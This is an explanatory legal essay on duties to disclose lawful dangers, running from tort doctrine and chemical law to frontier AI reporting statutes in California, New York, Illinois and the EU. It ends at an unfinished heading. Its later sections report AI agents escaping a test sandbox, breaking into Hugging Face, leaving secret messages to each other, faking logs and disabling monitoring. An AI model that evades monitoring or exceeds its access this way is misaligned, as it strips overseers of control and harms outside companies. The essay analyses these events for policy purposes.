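# Legal duties to disclose dangers that break no law, from medicines to frontier AI

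## What a duty to disclose a danger consists of

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to tell a regulator, a user, an investor or the person under threat about a danger. Such duties exist only in some fields, and they apply to groups including makers of medicines and chemicals, suppliers of nuclear parts, companies with public shareholders, engineers and, in many US states, psychotherapists. In other fields, a company that learns of a lawful danger, meaning a serious risk from conduct that no rule prohibits, can usually keep the knowledge to itself. Legislators have begun to write disclosure duties for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and most of the experience they can draw on comes from the older fields.

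*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (a general-purpose model that can serve many tasks) that could pose severe risks to public safety. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, including things its developer would rather it could not do. An AI agent is a model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, without a person approving each step.

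Suppose a developer runs a capability evaluation on a model it has not released. People with no laboratory training attempt one step in making a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some without, and those with help do much better. Nobody is harmed, and no law forbids training such a model or running such a test. The model is on the company's own servers, and perhaps thirty people know the result. Must the company, or any of those thirty people, tell anyone?

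As of September 2026, the United States had no broad requirement that AI developers publicly disclose alarming new capabilities before those capabilities cause concrete harm, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026) in a Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* They wrote that a company that discovers something alarming in testing may have no clear obligation to publish it unless there is also a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or an industry-specific trigger. A few states require certain AI incidents to be reported to government, but those statutes are exceptions to a much older rule that there is no general duty to disclose.

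### The default rule and its exceptions

In common-law systems, where judges build much of the law case by case, people generally have no duty to warn a stranger of danger. Nor does someone who comes across a person drowning generally have a legal duty to help, as the California Supreme Court observed in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). The usual justification is that people should be free to choose whether to aid a stranger without fear of a lawsuit. The court also cited the practical difficulty of setting a standard of unselfishness and of framing a workable rule for cases where fifty people could each have stepped in and none did.

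Knowing about a danger does not by itself create a legal duty. In *Brown*, three young athletes sued over sexual abuse by their coach. They alleged that the US Olympic Committee knew the sport's governing body, USA Taekwondo, was late in adopting a mandatory protection programme and had put it on probation for the delay. A lower court let the claim against USA Taekwondo go ahead because USA Taekwondo could discipline and ban the coach. It dismissed the claim against the Committee because the Committee's power over USA Taekwondo did not amount to control over the coach. The Supreme Court approved the lower court's method without ruling on how it applied to either defendant.

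English law starts from the same rule. In *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), police attended a crash on black ice, put up a "slow" sign, cleared the debris, then took the sign down and left without dealing with the ice. About twenty minutes later another driver skidded on the same patch, and two men died. The widow of one of them sued. The UK Supreme Court held unanimously that, on these assumed facts, the police had owed her husband no duty to protect him, because they had failed to confer a benefit and had not made matters worse in any way they could have foreseen. The judges did accept a new argument, that a person who intervenes may be liable if the intervention foreseeably stops somebody else from giving a warning. It failed here because the police had no reason to know that the driver in the first crash had been flagging down traffic until they arrived.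 A lawyer might try that argument against a company whose confidentiality agreement silenced an employee, though the case did not concern employment.

The exceptions are fairly settled in outline. American judges often look for them in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars. In *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties*, Schwartz and Appel (2011) go through the relevant chapter section by section. They are defence lawyers and urge courts to reject parts of the chapter as an expansion of liability. Delaware's courts had already declined to adopt any of it, so the details vary by state.

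A legislature can create a duty by statute. If the statute neither allows nor bars lawsuits, a court may infer from it a duty that injured people can enforce. The *Restatement*'s example is a landlord whose city requires working locks. A special relationship can also create a duty, either with the person in danger (an innkeeper and a guest, a school and its pupils) or with the person who is dangerous (a parent and a child, a therapist and a patient). Starting to help someone can create a duty as well, because anyone who takes on a rescue must carry it out with reasonable care.

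Under the exception that seems to fit AI best, someone whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk must take reasonable care to limit the harm, even if the conduct was blameless. For example, a golfer who hits a proper shot owes care to a person who then walks into the ball's path. A developer that has trained a dangerous model seems to be in much the same position. But reasonable care does not necessarily require telling anyone. The developer can argue that it meets the duty by keeping the model on its own servers, and that argument is good until somebody steals the model or the company decides to release it.

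A more basic problem with relying on any of these exceptions is that they are rules of negligence, which apply only after an injury, to decide who should pay for it. In the example of the biological test, there is no injured person to sue, so no court would have occasion to rule that a duty existed.

The last exception concerns half-truths, where a company's own words create the duty. In the California Supreme Court's *Rogers v. Warden* (1942), a widow alleged that, to get her signature on a deed, the defendants had told her she had no rights in some land when in fact she owned the minerals under it. They argued that they had no obligation to volunteer what they knew. The court answered with an older formula: "If he speaks at all he must make a full and fair disclosure." Section 1710 of the California Civil Code (2024) likewise defines deceit to include giving facts that are likely to mislead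 because others are missing. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the US Supreme Court similarly held that one of the main anti-fraud rules in federal securities law covers half-truths but not pure omissions.

When physical injury follows, the rule can protect people who never heard the half-truth. In the California Supreme Court's *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School Dist.* (1997), officials of three school districts had allegedly written glowing references for an administrator while knowing of complaints about sexual misconduct with pupils. A fourth district hired him, and a 13-year-old student there said he molested her. The court let her sue those who wrote the references for misrepresentation. It said they could have avoided liability by disclosing everything or by writing a "no comment" letter that confirmed the dates of employment and little else.

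The half-truth rule is a weak source of disclosure because a developer takes much less legal risk by publishing nothing than by publishing a reassuring safety summary that leaves out the biological result. The defendants in *Randi W.* warned that liability would push employers towards saying nothing, and the court accepted that effect only where the misstatement creates a substantial, foreseeable risk of physical injury. If legislators want developers to disclose the result, they have to require it.

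### Duty, permission and protection

Lawyers distinguish three positions that public debate about disclosure often confuses. A person with a duty must speak. A person with permission may speak, and no contract or secrecy rule prevents it. The law shields a person with protection from some of the consequences of speaking. The former employers in *Randi W.* had no duty to volunteer what they knew to a school that might hire the man, but they were free to do so. California law also partly protected them with a defence against defamation claims over references that they gave on request, without malice and on credible evidence.

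Frontier AI companies came to public attention over the second and third of these, permission and protection. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign an exit agreement that barred criticism of the company. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, puts the value of the shares he risked losing at roughly $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth. After press reports in May, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares and would drop the clauses barring criticism. Kokotajlo was still bound by the ordinary confidentiality obligations he took on when he joined.

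On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies hold much non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They said employees were among the few who could fill this gap, but "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity," while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An employee who reports a worrying biological test result may have no statutory protection, because the company has done nothing illegal.

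The letter contained four requests, all addressed to companies:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no financial retaliation for it;
- an anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
- a culture in which staff may raise concerns openly, with trade secrets kept safe;
- no retaliation against people who make confidential risk information public after other routes have failed.

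These are permissions and protections. Had every company agreed to all four, nobody at any of them would have had to report anything.

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) considered a case similar to the biological example. A routine internal evaluation shows that a new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, misstates the results in public and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether any of this was unlawful, and doubted that an employee who told the government in confidence would have any remedy if the company then fired them. The biological example involves no false public statement, so an employee there would have even less basis for claiming that the company broke the law.

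Their preferred remedy was a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety to the government or inside the company, even if their employer had broken no law. They consider it a strength that the bill places no affirmative obligation on companies. But this also means that a legislator would learn of the test only if one of the thirty people decided to risk a career. California and other states have since enacted or proposed their own protections.

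### What there is to report

A legislature that creates a duty to disclose dangers has to say what people must report. It could require reports of harms, near misses, dangerous properties or study results. A harm has already happened, such as a patient's death. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as two aircraft passing much too close. A dangerous property is a lasting fact about a thing, such as a valve's tendency to stick in the cold, and it exists even if nothing has gone wrong yet. A study result is evidence about a property, and it can be mistaken.

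Most AI reporting schemes concern the first two. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the main definitions of an AI incident. They found that the definitions of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and the EU's AI Act require that harm has occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public archive, also accepts "near harm". They add that mature high-risk industries routinely track near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

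Even a broad definition of "incident" would probably miss the biological test, because nothing happened or nearly happened. The developer only has a study result that points to a dangerous property. Kolt and colleagues address this by listing incidents (including near misses), safety evaluation results, and evidence of dangerous capabilities as separate items that developers should report. The last two overlap a good deal, but the choice between them matters when drafting the duty. If the duty covers dangerous properties, a company can argue that one evaluation has not established the property. But if it covers results, the company must report the evaluation itself, and the regulator will get many false alarms.

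### The seven choices

Every disclosure duty, old or new, settles seven matters, if only by leaving them to a court.

| Choice | Some options in the biological example |
|---|---|
| Who reports | The company, a named officer, the employee who ran the test, an outside laboratory under contract |
| Trigger | A single result, a repeated result, a decision to release the model, a first injury |
| Knowledge standard | The company knows that the model gives real help, reasonably believes it, or has information suggesting it |
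| Deadline | Hours, days or months, counting from the test, the write-up or management's conclusion |
| Recipient | A security agency, an AI regulator, other developers, the public |
| Permitted use | Whether the recipient may publish the report, pass it on, or rely on it to penalise the company |
| Sanction | A fine, a bar on release, personal liability, a claim for damages, or nothing |

The purpose of the duty comes before any of these. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also arrive at seven dimensions from a literature review, and they put the policy goal first. This order seems right, because a duty meant to save an identifiable person needs a fast deadline and must have that person as its recipient, whereas quarterly reports that the public never sees can be enough to show a government how quickly capabilities are growing.

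One weak choice can also undo the rest, as happened with California's child-abuse reporting law, which was also at issue in *Randi W.* The law named its reporters (among them people with custody of children), its trigger (child abuse), its knowledge standard (knowledge or reasonable suspicion) and its recipient (a child protective agency). The lower court's judges still split over whether the school officials had known enough to be required to report, and the dissenter objected that the law did not cover gossip or hearsay. The California Supreme Court left that question open and held that the girl could not sue under the reporting law, because it protected children in the reporters' own custody and she had attended a different district's school. A drafter who wants injured people to be able to sue over a missing report should say so in the statute.

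The effect of a disclosure deadline depends heavily on when it starts to run. Under US securities rules, a public company has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident, but Merken and Scarcella explain that the duty arises when the company determines that the incident is material to investors. A similar rule for AI tests would give the developer considerable control over the date, because it could commission a second and then a third evaluation before concluding anything.

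Kolt and colleagues call for disclosures to go to a government body that can keep secrets, understand what it reads, act on it and stay impartial. They concede that governments will need to build much of this capacity. Secrecy matters more here than in most fields because a detailed account of how a model helped novices towards a weapon is itself dangerous to circulate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends adverse-event reporting for AI and allows for reports that stay confidential within government, though its stated reason is to protect proprietary information. It also favours starting with narrow criteria and a tightly defined set of harms so that reports are consistent. That makes sense for a new agency with few staff, but if "harms" means injuries that have already occurred, the narrow criteria would not cover the biological test.

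## What frontier AI developers must report now

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law requiring some AI developers to report some dangers. The California and EU laws are in force, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Each law requires developers to report incidents quickly, but mostly only after harm has occurred. Governments learn of a worrying test result, like the one in the biological example, more slowly, through documents that the developer writes, usually when it releases the model.

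### California's SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, and the other two states copied most of its wording. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. The act applies to any "frontier developer", defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later rounds of training. Most of the duties fall only on "large frontier developers", which, with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

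Computing power is a convenient test because a company can usually tell before training whether the act will apply. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, put the number of models above the threshold in July 2026 at only a handful, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. But computing power is a rough guide to danger. If the developer in the biological example had got the same result from a smaller model, SB 53 would have required nothing of it for that model. The act does require a state department to recommend changes to the thresholds every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

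A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it decides which capabilities are dangerous, tests for them, reduces the risk and responds to incidents. It breaks the law if it doesn't follow the framework. So if a company promised in its framework to tell the government whenever a model crossed a biological threshold, California could enforce the promise. But the act doesn't require companies to make that promise, and a company can later remove it by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days.

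The framework deals with "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines in two parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. And in that incident the model must do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
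- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere. In the biological example, the developer might invoke this exception by arguing that the model only repeated what textbooks contain. The state would answer that the novices did better with the model than without it.

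A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. A smaller frontier developer's report contains little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact material where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it generally has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years. Sharing a model with an outside laboratory for testing does not count as release, so no report is due while only the company and its testers have the model.

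SB 53 separately requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they choose another "reasonable schedule" and notify the office of it in writing. The office must restrict access to staff who need to know, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request.

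This is the only part of SB 53 under which the state routinely learns about an unreleased model's risks when nothing has gone wrong. The company sends only a summary of its assessment, so it chooses how much to say about an awkward result. The duty also covers only risks from internal use. A company could plausibly leave out a test of whether novices can make a weapon with the model's help, because that test is mainly about what outsiders might do if the model were released or stolen.

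SB 53 also has a version of the half-truth rule. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The rule is broader than the older case law because the state does not have to show that anyone relied on the statement or was injured. But the rule does not require a company to say anything.

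### What counts as a critical safety incident in California

The fast duty applies to a "critical safety incident". The act lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make the model what it is), or changing or stealing them, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
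- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk and does not happen in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed. If thieves copy the weights of a model that can help with bioweapons, the theft alone is not a critical safety incident. The developer does not have to report it until someone has died or been injured, and by then the copy may have been circulating for months.

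A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer learns that the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so a developer that learned of an imminent danger outside the act's four categories of incident would have no deadline under this act.

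The act does not define "discovering", so a company that has seen odd behaviour in its logs can say it is still investigating and has not yet discovered an incident. The securities rule on cybersecurity incidents has the same weakness.

California's attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Members of the public can report incidents too, but they cannot obtain the companies' reports. The office will instead produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, beginning on 1 January 2027. The act does not stop the state from using a report against the company that filed it.

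The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company at the bottom of the "large" category, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no penalty under the act if it fails to. This looks like a gap that other drafters should avoid.

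### What New York and Illinois change

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, still gives New York's thresholds as 100 deaths or injuries and $100 million in computing costs, which come from the version the legislature replaced. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same 50-person threshold and the same four kinds of incident as California's law.

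New York's deadline is 72 hours instead of 15 days. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The second trigger is good drafting because a company can delay a formal determination but has much less control over what it learns.

In New York, reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The large developers fund the office. Companies must submit summaries of internal risk quarterly unless the office agrees to another schedule, whereas in California the company can choose another schedule alone. The office can also write rules that add reporting requirements, so New York could in principle require companies to report test results without a new statute.

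The version that New York discarded had a broader trigger. The earlier bill text published by the New York State Senate defined a "safety incident" as an event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", whether or not anyone was injured. Its list of events included a model acting autonomously in a way that no user had requested. New York adopted California's definition instead, which made the two states' rules more uniform but removed most of New York's coverage of near misses.

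Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, has the same 72-hour deadline, counted from reasonable belief. Levi and colleagues note that reports go directly to both the emergency management agency and the state attorney general, who can sue the company. From 2028 a large developer must also publish a framework and pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. Neither California nor New York requires audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed text of the bill from before final passage, also included California's requirement for quarterly summaries of internal risk.

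### The European duty

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents, and to report relevant information about them and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The report goes to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

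Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This list is longer than California's and has no 50-person threshold, so a single death can be enough. But like most of California's list, it applies only once harm has happened, and lawyers can disagree about its scope.

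The definition concerns AI systems, while Article 55 concerns models. A chatbot, for example, is a system that contains a model. A provider could argue that a model misbehaving in a laboratory is not yet part of any system, though agents with tools and a network connection fit the word "system" quite well.

It is less clear whether the duty covers models that are not yet on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release from the act, except for testing in real-world conditions. But recital 115, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, says a provider should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Recitals guide interpretation but cannot override an article, so the text better supports a developer who argues that an unreleased model is exempt, at least until its tests affect somebody outside the company.

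The details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The code sets these deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
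- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

The company then reports updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the chain of events, the harm, the model involved and the response. They should also include related patterns, such as data on near misses. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports.

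The argument over "serious incident" affects the five-day category in practice. Article 3(49) does not list a cybersecurity breach as a harm in its own right. Signatories to the code have in effect agreed to treat breaches as reportable, but a company that has not signed can argue that a breach counts only if it leads to one of the harms the act lists.

The incident duties compare as follows under the seven choices:

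| Choice | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developer | Same | Same | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same | Same | Serious incident |
| Knowledge standard | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | Awareness of the model's involvement, under the code |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
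| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office, sometimes national authorities |
| Permitted use | Sharing within government; no public access | Same | Same in the engrossed bill | Confidential handling by officials |
| Maximum sanction | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

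The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million. The Commission has had the power to fine model providers only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it will use that power.

### Federal law and the White House accord

No US federal statute requires an AI developer to report a dangerous finding or an AI incident, unless it involves one of the general triggers that Merken and Scarcella list, such as a data breach.

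The federal government once imposed a reporting duty that fitted the biological example almost exactly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations to give the government the results of their safety testing. Until official testing guidance existed, those results expressly included any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use. The duty did not depend on an injury or a release. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and a president can just as easily remove any reporting duty that rests on an executive order alone.

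In December 2025 the Trump administration directed the Federal Communications Commission to start considering whether to adopt a federal reporting standard that would displace state laws. Crowell considers it uncertain whether the commission could do so without a clear delegation from Congress. A later order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and let the director of the National Security Agency decide how much computing power causes a model to be covered by the scheme.

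The state laws allow for a federal standard. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and a developer can then comply with that instead. The federal standard need not require reports to California. New York's version requires the developer to send the state a copy of its federal report at the same time, which seems wiser for a state that wants to keep learning about incidents.

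On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter, November 2026.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor may well find something dangerous, but a voluntary commitment to hire one does not create a legal duty to tell the government about it.

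### The break-in at Hugging Face

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives an early account of a July 2026 test in which OpenAI measured how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and had put the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. By OpenAI's account, they reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, might hold the answers to the test, and they broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

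Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the state's later figures of about 700 agents and roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July.

California's law, SB 53, was in force, but the state decided it did not apply to the break-in. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office also told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

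The parts of the definition that depend on harm are easy to rule out. Accounts of the break-in describe no death or bodily injury, and nobody has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion. KQED gives roughly these reasons, but it is not quite right in adding that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion applies only to the deception clause, which KQED does not mention, and covers only evaluations designed to bring out deception of the developer.

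Whether the deception clause applies is much harder to decide. Mission Local, drawing on an investigation by the nonprofit evaluator METR, reports that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is plainly a deceptive technique against monitoring. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so it does not seem to be a test "designed to elicit" false logs.

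The remaining requirement is that the deception show materially increased catastrophic risk. The state could argue that five datasets fall far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. But the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are in the act's definition of catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents did this together without the company that ran them noticing, which is at least some evidence that a worse incident had become more likely. The state was not clearly wrong, but a reporting requirement that leaves such a case in doubt gives every developer a credible argument for not reporting.

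New York's and Illinois's laws would have led to the same argument because they use the same definition. Their shorter deadline would have made no difference. New York's discarded text would have fitted the break-in far better, because nobody had asked the agents to attack another company.

Mission Local lists other events that SB 53 did not cover. Systems at Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

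OpenAI notified EU authorities, but this does not establish that the break-in was legally a serious incident, since a cautious company may report an event even if it doubts it has to. Under the Code of Practice, a serious cyberattack must be reported within five days. Under the act alone, the Commission would have to show, for example, serious harm to property or that access to the five datasets breached data-protection obligations. OpenAI could not rely fully on the exemption for testing before release, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part alongside a more capable pre-release model, and the attack reached a real company's servers.

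On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two much older and broader bodies of law: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled its experiments while using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

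The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If both figures are right, more than fifty remained unpublished, and the attorney general learned the total during an investigation. The count does not measure how serious each incident was, and the state objects that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all of them. A duty to file even a short description of each loss of control would have met much of that objection.

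OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes him describing "an extensive and transparent effort" since the break-in, including detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. Pusateri said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI itself had argued in August that California's rules should go beyond reporting.

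Boone also reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because these agents were doing work and not being tested, the evaluation exclusion would be harder to invoke than it was for the break-in. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI filed a critical safety incident report about them, because such reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

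A court could order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits and pay $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. But unfair-competition and nuisance law set no reporting deadline and name no agency to receive reports. The deception claim also depends on what OpenAI told the public, so the state would have fewer grounds for that claim against a company that had made fewer promises.

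### The biological test under each law

If the developer in the biological example is large and got its result this week, it has no critical safety incident to report in California, because nobody has suffered harm and the model has deceived no one. The result might appear in the next quarterly summary to the Office of Emergency Services if the company treats it as part of an assessment of internal use. Otherwise, the first certain deadline is the day of release, when the company must publish a summary of the assessment and its result, which it may redact to protect public safety.

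A company owes a transparency report only if it releases the model, but the more alarming the result, the stronger its reasons to hold the model back. It can still use the model internally, and the state will then learn of the danger only through whatever the confidential summaries contain.

From January the position in New York will be much the same, unless the new office uses its rulemaking power to require more. In Illinois, from 2028, an auditor will check the company's compliance and might notice if it has left a serious result out of its assessments.

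The EU's incident duty does not apply either, because the test led to no harm. But a company that has signed the Code of Practice must give the AI Office a report containing its evaluation results and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk before it places a model on the European market. European officials should therefore see the biological result before customers can use the model, while California allows the developer to publish its summary on the day of release. The AI Act separately requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. That notice need not include the biological result.

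Federal law does not require frontier AI developers to report anything. The duties that do exist all fall on the company, so none of the thirty people who know the result has to report it, though the state laws protect some employees who choose to.

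## Reporting a dangerous finding before anyone is hurt

A dangerous finding is a test result or other evidence that something could cause serious harm. No AI law now in force sets a short deadline for reporting such a finding when no harm has followed. American chemical companies have had such a duty since 1 January 1977, when section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) took effect. Makers of pesticides, nuclear parts and consumer goods have similar duties. All four duties depend on what a company learns, and it may have to report even if nobody is ill and it has broken no rule.

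### Chemicals

Section 8(e) of the U.S. Toxic Substances Control Act requires anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical to inform the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. They don't have to report if they actually know that the EPA already has adequate information.

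The sentence does not define "substantial risk" or "immediately". EPA explained both in guidance it issued in 1978 and revised in the Federal Register (2003). A risk is substantial if it is of considerable concern, given how serious and how likely the effect is. For cancer, birth defects, mutations, death and lasting incapacity, EPA gives little weight to likelihood and treats the chemical's presence on the market as enough evidence that people are exposed to it. For most environmental effects, the company also needs some reason to expect significant exposure. The chemical's economic benefits and the cost of restricting it are irrelevant.

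The evidence should reliably connect the effect to the chemical, but it does not have to be conclusive. A controlled animal experiment can be enough, and EPA wants preliminary results from unfinished studies where appropriate. Before reporting evidence from cells in a dish, a company may consider whether other findings support it. Weak pieces of evidence can also be reportable in combination. In EPA's example, dizziness among a group of exposed workers would not normally be serious enough to report, but it may be together with early laboratory results that show damage to the nervous system.

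EPA originally read "immediately" as within 15 working days and extended this to 30 calendar days in 2003. Emergencies such as a dangerous spill still require a telephone call as soon as the company knows. The 30 days begin when any officer or employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of the information obtains it. This starting point is much harder to manipulate than California's "discovering", which is undefined.

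Those officers and employees also have a personal duty to report. Most can meet it by reporting internally if their company has a procedure that specifies what staff must submit and to whom, and warns them of the penalties for not reporting. The company must then tell each employee who reports, in writing, whether it passed the report to EPA. If it did not, it must also tell them that the law protects their right to report to EPA themselves. The officials in charge of reporting remain personally liable even with such a procedure. Without one, employees remain responsible until EPA has the information.

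This is a good model for AI companies because it gives the researcher who ran the test a duty that is easy to meet and prevents managers from shelving the result without telling that researcher.

### Pesticides, nuclear parts and consumer goods

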